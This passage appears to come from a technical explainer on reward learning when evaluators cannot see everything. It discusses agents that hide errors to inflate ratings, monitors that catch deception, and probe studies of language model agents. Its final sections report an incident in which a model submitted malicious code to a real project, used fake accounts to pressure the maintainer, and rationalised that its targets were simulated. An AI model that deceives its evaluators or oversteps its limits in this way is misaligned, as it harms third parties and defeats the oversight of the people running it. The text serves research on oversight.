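J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

The trained policy has a higher J_obs than the best policy but a lower J. Its E⁺ − E⁻ must therefore be higher, so it has a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both.

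The theorem doesn't put a bound on how much value is lost. It also applies to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on comparisons without fitting a separate reward function. The same incentive can lead the agent to hide bad outcomes that happened by chance, as well as those it caused.

### What the comparisons still reveal

The program could do better if it knew the person's beliefs, because it could then look for returns that explain the choices given what the person thought had happened. In the CUDA example, it would treat the rating of −2 for a silent log as an average of the returns for stopping and for a hidden failure.

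Some ambiguity can remain even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of the person's beliefs. The person's choices depend only on the average return over what they think may have happened, so the comparisons can't detect a change to the returns that leaves all these averages the same. The change must also be one that can result from altering the fixed reward assigned to each state. Lang and colleagues prove that the comparisons leave exactly these changes, plus a constant, undetermined.

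The CUDA example has this problem because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the person thinks the two cases are equally likely, adding 20 to the reward for success with suppression and subtracting 20 from the reward for success without it would not change any of their choices. But an agent trained on the changed reward would hide its errors.

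In the NumPy example the ambiguity disappears. The log is the same whether the agent skips the installation or succeeds quietly, but the states the agent passes through when it skips also occur in episodes with unambiguous logs. Those episodes determine the return for skipping, and the rating of the shared log then determines the return for quiet success.

In a small test with four settings, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version given the simulated person's beliefs found it in three. In the fourth, a CUDA case, that version's policy still hid errors. Both CUDA cases were ambiguous, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the other to luck. They also give an example in which some rewards that fit a person's choices perfectly lead to worse policies than maximising J_obs would.

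If there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. But nobody can write down a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of states in a realistic task. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore models people as judging a limited set of features, such as whether a robot grasped a ball. The ambiguity disappears if people's beliefs about the observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

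The program doesn't need to know the person's own features for this. A richer set of features is enough if it can express everything the person's features can and still leaves no ambiguity. Lang and Forré suggest getting such a set from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they have not tested the idea.

### Evaluators who were misled

Experiments have produced inflated ratings. Lang and Forré describe one from 2017 in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand. They sometimes thought the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, and so rewarded the wrong behaviour. In 2024, Denison and colleagues reported a language model that edited a file to make a checklist look complete to a simulated evaluator. In the same year, Wen and colleagues found that language models trained on human feedback led human raters with limited time or expertise to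 think that answers and programs were better than they were.

Showing people more would not have been enough in the last of these experiments, because the raters could already read the whole answer. A rater who can't tell whether a program is correct is in the same position as one who can't see it run.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, try to close the gap without modelling anyone's beliefs. They train a second model, the monitor, to read the full record of what the agent did and point out deception. A verifier checks each accusation, and the agent loses reward if the verifier confirms it. They prove that this removes the incentive to deceive if the expected penalty for every deceptive policy exceeds what that policy gains from the evaluator's errors. In the CUDA example, a penalty of more than 3 for each hidden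 failure would be enough, because the person overrates each one by 3.

The verifier may make mistakes, as long as they don't make a wrong accusation score better than a right one and the penalty still outweighs the gain. In tests with three small language models on role-playing, web search and online shopping, the method reduced deception and improved task success compared with the strongest alternatives. It also worked when the monitor was weaker than the agent. But it needs a complete record of the agent's actions, and some of an agent's effects may never appear in one.

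### When the learner's beliefs are wrong

In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) study the reverse case, in which the program that learns the reward can't see the state. The hidden state might be a chatbot user's intent. The program has a POMDP estimated from data, with slightly wrong transition and observation probabilities. It uses this model to compute a belief about the state at every step of every recorded episode, then fits a reward to people's comparisons. Zolnouri and Cayci assume that the comparisons reflect the correct beliefs, which excludes the failures that Lang and colleagues describe.

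A wrong model adds a new error at every update. Whether these errors accumulate depends on how quickly the environment's past stops affecting its present state, which is called its mixing rate.

Suppose a clean well becomes contaminated with probability 0.10 each month, and a contaminated one clears with probability 0.30. The program uses 0.05 instead of 0.10. It starts with a well known to be clean and gets no test results. Its estimate of the probability of contamination is too low by 0.05 after one month and by 0.08 after two, and the error then levels off at about 0.11. Only about 60% of the existing error carries over each month, because the well's earlier condition matters less over time. If contamination never cleared, about 90% would carry over, and the error would reach 0.26 after about a year.

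Zolnouri and Cayci measure mixing by κ_P, the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities from any two states. In the well that clears, the overlap is 0.3 for "clean" plus 0.1 for "contaminated", or 0.4. Observations matter too, because Bayes' rule can enlarge the difference between two beliefs. If κ_O is the smallest overlap between the observation probabilities in any two states, then

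α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_O)

and, provided that α is below 1,

average belief error after t steps ≤ c(1 − αᵗ)/(1 − α)

Here c is an upper bound on the error that one update adds, and it is proportional to the errors in the model's parameters. The belief error never exceeds c/(1 − α), however long the episode. This bound is 2c when α = 0.5. In a four-state example from the paper, with κ_P = 0.71 and κ_O = 0.32, α is 0.88 and the bound is about 8c.

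More informative observations raise α, which weakens the guarantee. They normally improve a belief, but they also move it further, and the formula covers the worst case, in which a wrong model moves the belief in the wrong direction. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so beliefs may stay accurate when it doesn't hold.

The condition can't hold if two states never lead to the same next state. It therefore fails in environments with permanent losses, such as a fishery where an extinct stock stays extinct and a healthy one never dies out in a single year. In Zolnouri and Cayci's simulations with 20 hidden states, the belief error rose and then levelled off as predicted, but they had selected models that met the condition.

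### Too few comparisons or a wrong model

The belief errors distort the features that the program uses to explain people's choices. Leaving out logarithms, Zolnouri and Cayci's bound has the form

error in the learned reward ≤ C₁√(d/N) + C₂√ε

where N is the number of comparisons, d is the number of features in the reward, and ε is a limit on the average belief error. The first term comes from having too few comparisons and the second from the wrong model. A hundred times as many comparisons reduce the first term tenfold but do nothing for the second. To halve the second, the belief error has to fall to a quarter. Once N is well above the order of 1/ε, more comparisons bring little improvement in the bound, and the effort is better spent on the model.

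The hospital records in the section on sepsis had the same limitation. Adding more records made the estimate of a drug's effect more precise but did not remove its bias.

Both constants in the bound can be enormous because they contain a factor that grows exponentially with the length of an episode. The factor arises because people almost always choose the same episode when two differ greatly in return, so their choices reveal little about the size of the difference. With the ten-step episodes in Zolnouri and Cayci's simulations, this factor is about 10. With 100 steps and otherwise the same settings, it would be almost 500 million.

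In those simulations, the error in the reward fell as the number of comparisons rose from 10 to 50,000, and it generally increased with the belief error. Zolnouri and Cayci generated the comparisons from the assumed formula and distorted the features directly instead of running a wrong model, so the tests check only the last step of the argument.

The program also needs a way to get its model. Zolnouri and Cayci analyse a method that improves a rough initial model using recorded observations and actions. In simulations with 80,000 episodes, 20 rounds of the method reduced the model's error to about 42% of its starting value, and the error was then levelling off. Their guarantee requires an initial model that is already close to the true one.

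### Confusing goals with predictions

People can also see everything that happened and still be wrong about what would happen next. Raters often judge short clips, and may prefer a clip because of where they think it leads. For example, someone who cares only about who wins a chess game may prefer a clip in which a player captures the queen, because they expect that player to win.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024) show in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* how a learner can mistake such a prediction for a goal. Suppose six squares stand in a row, with a treasure worth 10 on square 6 and a robot on square 2. Each step gives a reward of −1. The robot moves one step left to square 1 in clip A, and two steps right to square 4 in clip B.

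A person who knows the layout prefers B because it leaves the treasure two steps away, compared with five after A. But a person who believes the row wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, thinks A leaves the treasure one step away. They expect a total of 10 − 2 = 8 from A and 10 − 4 = 6 from B, so they choose A.

A learner that knows the row doesn't wrap around, and assumes the person knows this too, can explain this choice only by supposing that the person wants the robot at the left end. It then learns a reward for going there, even though the person's goal was the treasure.

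Marklund and Van Roy's remedy is to score each clip by its bootstrapped return, the reward within the clip plus a value V for its final state:

score = r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_T₋₁, a_T₋₁) + V(s_T)

The learner estimates r and V together from the choices. V represents what the person expects to happen after a clip ends, and it can be wrong. Only r goes into the agent's objective. The learner can separate the two because V cancels out when both clips end in the same state, so those choices depend on r alone.

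They tested this with two simulated people on a 5 × 5 grid. Both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner, but only one believed that the grid wrapped around. The people made different choices, yet the learner recovered the same reward from both. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons of three-state clips to reach an average error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when expectations about the future had more influence on the choices, and faster when both clips ended in the same state.

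Marklund and Van Roy compare this with two other assumptions a learner might make. The usual one in RLHF is that people consider only the reward within the clip. The other is that people judge each action by its advantage, meaning how close it is to the best action available. The table shows whether unlimited comparisons lead to the right reward under each assumption.

| How people really choose | Learner assumes reward within the clip | Learner assumes advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
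|---|---|---|---|
| Reward within the clip | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advantage | Only if their beliefs are right | Only if their beliefs are right | Only if their beliefs are right |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped return is therefore the safest assumption of the three, but it doesn't help if people judge actions by their advantage and are wrong about the environment.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows with a simple example that even a slight confusion of means with ends can be serious. In a different example, suppose an agent must pass through a door to collect a treasure worth 10, which ends the episode, and the learned reward also gives 0.11 for each step spent at the door. With γ = 0.99, staying at the door forever is worth 0.11 × 100 = 11, while collecting the treasure on the next step is worth about 10. The agent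 therefore never goes in, although the mistaken reward per step is only about 1% of the treasure's value.

### How accurate the model of the person must be

All these remedies rely on a model of how people choose or act, and that model will always be somewhat wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. Their learner observes people performing a task and infers the reward that best explains what those people do.

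In the worst case, a small error in the model of a person's behaviour can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. If actions can take any value in a continuous range, then for any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose real reward is very far from the inferred one. This person differs from the model only in a tiny range around each recorded action. These differences barely affect the overall probabilities, but all the learner's data come from those ranges. However, real people are unlikely to differ from a model in exactly the places that the data cover.

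Hong and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error in the inferred reward. Averaged over possible data, the squared error is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so improving that model lowers the bound. The proof assumes, roughly, that as a reward parameter increases, an action that has become less likely never becomes more likely again. This assumption often seems natural, but it fails even in some simple navigation problems.

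If the person is wrong about the environment's transitions, the bound also contains the square of the effective horizon, as the planning bounds in earlier sections did. In one simulated test, moves on a grid went astray 30% of the time, but the person thought the rate was lower. They headed past dangerous squares to a distant goal when a nearer, safer reward was the better choice. A learner that assumed they knew the true risk inferred the wrong value for the goal. The error in the inferred reward grew with the person's error about the risk, without any jumps.

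Hong and colleagues repeated the test with ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player has to land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crashed before they moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-perfect play therefore inferred the wrong location for the pad. Its estimate steadily improved as Hong and colleagues brought the assumed model of the players closer to how they actually played.

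They measured the error in the reward itself, not the harm from acting on it. An agent may later use the reward in a different environment, and any small error may lead to a much worse policy in some environments.

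## Language model agents and the gap between belief and action

The planners in earlier sections choose the action that looks best under their beliefs. When such a planner acts badly, its beliefs or its objective are at fault. A language model agent is not built to choose actions this way. It reads a description of its situation, usually writes out some reasoning, and then names an action. Its design doesn't guarantee that the action follows from what the network has inferred about the state, so correcting its beliefs might not correct its behaviour.

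To test this, researchers need a measure of belief that doesn't depend on the agent's actions. The theorems about competent agents don't provide one, because they recover the world model from behaviour. Researchers therefore use probes, which are small classifiers that predict a fact about the state, such as the agent's position, from a neural network's activations. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes its input.

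### Maps read from activations

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on grids drawn in text. The agent had to reach a goal square one move at a time. It saw the whole grid at every step, so its errors can't come from missing observations. It chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on 7 × 7 grids and 78.7% on 15 × 15 grids.

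Arghal and colleagues recorded activations just before the model began to reason and trained a probe to predict from them whether each square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The probe was right about roughly 70% of squares. The resulting maps put the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions but often got the walls wrong.

For each map, Arghal and colleagues worked out which moves would have been optimal if the map had been correct. On average, 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves were optimal on its decoded map. The table shows how this varied with the density of walls, where 1 is a full maze. (With no walls, the agent made no mistakes.)

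| Wall density | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that fit the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Wrong beliefs appear to account for more than half of the errors, but their share is smallest in mazes, where the agent errs most. Some wrong moves must also match the agent's beliefs by chance. In an open grid, two of the four directions usually lead closer to the goal, so even a random map would justify some wrong moves.

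The decoded maps also matched the agent's moves less well overall than the true grid did, 82.5% against about 87%. If the agent had been acting on those maps, we would expect them to match better. Arghal and colleagues suggest that picking a single most likely position discards the agent's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps did match better than the true grid, but allowing more candidates also makes the test easier to pass.

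Some errors had little to do with where things were. In one version of the task, the grid contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress. That association could be a preference for keys or a false belief that the key would be needed, and either would produce the same moves.

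### A key, a door and two kinds of loss

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built on this study to separate beliefs, preferences and choices. It used the same model and a single 9 × 9 grid, in which the agent has to fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach the goal. Each of the 142 possible states combines the agent's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. The prompt again showed the agent everything. The data cover 200 runs and 3,194 decisions.

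One probe predicted the agent's position, another whether it had the key, and another whether the door was open. Okcu and colleagues combined these predictions into a belief, a probability for each of the 142 states. They inferred the agent's preferences from its choices, by fitting a value g to every state so that

Pr(action a in state s) ∝ e^g(s′)

where s′ is the state that the action leads to. This is the model of imperfect choice from the two previous sections, applied to a language model instead of a person.

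Two quantities then follow, with averages taken over the decoded belief:

R = (value of the best single action) − (value of the action taken)

I = (value of choosing after learning the state) − (value of the best single action)

The belief-action gap, R, is the value the agent loses by not taking the action its own belief favours. The value of perfect information about the state is I. In a made-up example from the paper, the agent's action is worth 2.47 on average, the best single action is worth 3.95, and choosing after learning the state would be worth 5.34. R is therefore 3.95 − 2.47 = 1.48, and I is 5.34 − 3.95 = 1.39.

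Neither quantity detects a confident mistake. After a clear reading, the agent in the water-supply example believes the chance of danger is 0.014 and opens the supply. Opening is the best action under that belief, so R is 0, and I is only about 0.28. The agent has no belief-action gap, but its belief is false, and opening the supply leaves the village 1.6 worse off than treating the water would.

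Okcu and colleagues calculated both quantities for an action they forced the model to choose before any reasoning, and again for the action it chose after reasoning.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap, all decisions | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Belief-action gap, all probes correct | 0.514 | 0.288 |
| Belief-action gap, states new to the probes | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect information, all decisions | 0.214 | 0.314 |
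| Value of perfect information, all probes correct | 0.163 | 0.266 |
| Value of perfect information, states new to the probes | 0.384 | 0.472 |

Reasoning brought the agent's actions closer to what its decoded beliefs favoured, but those beliefs became less precise. In states that were new to the probes, the most likely decoded position was within one square of the truth 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterwards. The improvement in behaviour therefore doesn't seem to come from more precise beliefs about the grid. A gap between belief and action also remained in the 2,465 decisions where every probe was correct both before and after reasoning.

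The size of the gap is less certain because it depends on the inferred values, which predict behaviour poorly. In new states they predicted 29.2% of the model's actions before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. Part of the measured gap may therefore come from poorly fitted values rather than from the agent ignoring its beliefs. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, and the values have no natural unit, so the gaps of 0.467 before and 0.268 after aren't on one fixed scale. However, the gap did fall under every setting of the choice model that they tried.

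A control experiment in a four-room grid is some evidence that the network had information it didn't use. When Okcu and colleagues fitted the same kind of value model to the best moves instead of the agent's own, its accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%, so the activations were detailed enough to distinguish good moves from bad ones. But the value model learned which moves were good from the labels, so this doesn't prove that the network had computed this itself.

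Okcu and colleagues say their measurements can't identify the cause of each failure, and they don't count how many came from misjudging the state, preferring the wrong outcome or acting against available information. Wrong preferences are especially hard to isolate, because the value of the next square includes what the agent expects to happen after it. An agent that aims for the goal but plans a bad route will appear to prefer the wrong squares. Marklund and Van Roy's learner had the same problem when it mistakenly treated a person's prediction as a goal.

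### Choices that change while the answers stay the same

Okcu and colleagues also measured the model's beliefs by asking it questions about the grid. In three decisions, the agent walked into a wall even though the model correctly answered that the way was blocked.

Three cases are weak evidence, but a larger test gave similar results. For 46 decisions, Okcu and colleagues stopped the model after each sentence of its reasoning and asked it six questions: whether there was a wall on each of its four sides, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. They also recorded which action it would have chosen at each point.

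The preferred action changed 682 times, but only 14 of these changes coincided with any of the six answers becoming right or wrong. The preferred action went from optimal to worse 161 times. All six answers stayed correct in 66 of these cases, at least one answer was wrong but had already been wrong before the change in another 89, and the correctness of an answer changed in the remaining six. New mistakes about the immediate surroundings therefore explain very few of the changes for the worse. But the questions don't cover the rest of the route, so they would have missed a mistake about what lay several squares ahead.

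The model's preference for an action usually settled about halfway through its reasoning. In 753 decisions, Okcu and colleagues could find the sentence that stated the choice. The preference had nearly always settled before that sentence, typically 523 tokens earlier (a token is a word or part of a word). Much of the reasoning that appeared to lead to the choice was therefore written after the preference had settled.

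Even so, the reasoning text strongly affected the action. Okcu and colleagues took the prompt from one decision, including the correct grid, and added the beginning of the model's reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. The model gave the move from the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move it had originally chosen for that prompt only 0.13 to 0.17. Telling the model to disregard the borrowed reasoning almost never restored the original move.

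Okcu and colleagues inserted a single sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched to that choice every time when its confidence in its eventual action was below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when that confidence was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases.

### What probes can establish

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the network uses it. One probe could use the activations over the last 12 tokens of reasoning to predict fairly well how settled the model's choice was. Okcu and colleagues then tried to control the choice by editing the same activations. Pushing them in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than pushing them in a random direction. Replacing the activations for all 12 tokens with those from another decision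 worked in 20.8% of cases, still far less often than adding a sentence. Arghal and colleagues likewise found that edits changed the agent's behaviour only when applied to all layers at once.

The failed edits don't prove that the network doesn't use the information, since other edits might work. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is missing, because the network may hold it elsewhere or in a form the probe can't read. The probes found the agent's position less accurately after the agent had reasoned, but the grid was still in the prompt, so the network could refer back to it.

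Asking the model directly avoids some of these problems. In 15 states, its answers about adjacent walls were always right, while the probes' accuracy ranged from 73% to 100%, depending on the direction. But answering a question takes a separate run of the network, which may compute information that played no part in the original decision, so Okcu and colleagues leave the answers out of their calculation of the belief-action gap.

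### Grids covered in fog

Arghal and colleagues also tried a partially observable version, in which the agent sees only squares up to three steps away and walls block its view. Squares it has seen stay on its map, and the prompt includes its earlier moves.

The model often revisited the same places for no reason, walked into walls and headed for dead ends that were already on its map. Giving it more time to reason didn't help. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, didn't walk into walls but made the other mistakes. Both models reasoned mostly about the next step and rarely about earlier ones.

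Hidden squares can't explain why an agent would walk into a dead end it has already seen. Most of the observed faults look like failures to use information. Arghal and colleagues described this behaviour but did not measure how common it was, and they left partial observability to future work. Models have improved considerably since GPT-5.1, so the same test might now give a different result.

### A test that reached real people

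In the most serious recent case, the hidden fact was whether the people affected were real. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models' hacking abilities, and had given them access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute had not told the models to stay off the internet.

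Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to selected partners, had to retrieve data from a simulated network. When its early attempts failed, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

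The obvious explanation is a mistaken belief, since the model was being tested and may have thought the maintainer was part of the test. In August, AISI was still unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that, in its reasoning, the model recognised the site as real but treated the developers on it as part of the exercise.

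AISI and Anthropic both published investigations in October. AISI (2026) examined the alignment failures behind the incident, meaning the ways the model did not act as intended. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the technical results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They recreated the situation in a simulation so that no further attack could reach anyone.

The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes how the researchers gave the model a summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. In some versions, they edited the summary to say that the target was a real person unrelated to the evaluation, but the attack rate did not fall.

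If the model had attacked only because it thought the maintainer was simulated, and had believed the edited summary, it should have stopped. It did not stop, so at least one of those assumptions must be false.

### Disbelief, recklessness and momentum

The model may not have believed the summary. Suppose that 99% of the situations like this that an agent meets are simulated, and that one simulation in ten describes the target as real, to make the exercise convincing, while real situations always do. By Bayes' rule, the description raises the probability that the target is real from 1% to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.099), or about 9%. An agent could therefore read the description, reason correctly and still be 91% sure that nobody real was involved, and in the replay it would have been right.

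But a 9% chance of harming a real person is normally reason enough to stop. With these figures, an agent that weighed the risk would continue only if it counted the harm as less than about ten times the benefit of the attack. Disbelief therefore explains the behaviour only if the agent gave the harm little weight or was almost certain that the target was simulated. If it started out 99.99% certain, the description would raise the chance of a real target to only about 0.1%.

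A lack of information alone doesn't explain the evidence very well. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. This resembles the case of the agent that walked into a wall after correctly describing it, and it has the same weakness as evidence, because a direct question may produce a judgement that the model never made while working on the task.

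Mythos 5 also gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. According to The Indian Express, it never made the opposite mistake of wrongly arguing that a simulated target was real. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, in which a model shapes its argument to fit the conclusion that lets it continue the task. On this account, the stated belief is partly a result of the decision to attack, so it can't be the cause of that decision. However, a model trained mostly in simulations might make the same one-sided mistakes out of habit.

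Anthropic had already examined four other incidents in September, in which a misconfiguration connected Claude to the open internet. Mistaken belief is a better explanation for those incidents, because the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Even so, Anthropic's assessment treated biased reasoning and recklessness as separate problems. An agent can be genuinely unsure whether a target is real and still be reckless if it attacks without finding out.

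Alternatively, the model may have continued the attack because it had already begun it. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began". The model persisted even after Anthropic told it that the developers were real and that it was on the wrong path to completing its task. An agent that believed it was on the wrong path would have had no reason to continue, whether or not the targets were simulated. The borrowed reasoning in Okcu and colleagues' experiment had a similarly strong influence on a much smaller model, though only for single moves on a grid.

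The record of an attack in progress can be only part of the explanation, because other models responded to it differently. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Something about Mythos 5, such as its training, made the attack much more likely. But Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from several companies, so the problem isn't unique to Mythos 5.

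Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) summarises the dispute: the cause could be improved training or the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. If awareness is the cause, believing that a situation is a test can have opposite effects on behaviour. An agent that thinks no real people are involved may see no harm in attacking, while one that thinks evaluators are watching for misconduct may hold back. The second agent might then behave worse when it believes it is not being tested.

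Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated. They also warn that invalid justifications could make agents harder to monitor. A monitor that reads "the target is simulated" may classify the attack as an honest mistake, even though the agent would still have attacked if it had been given the correct information.
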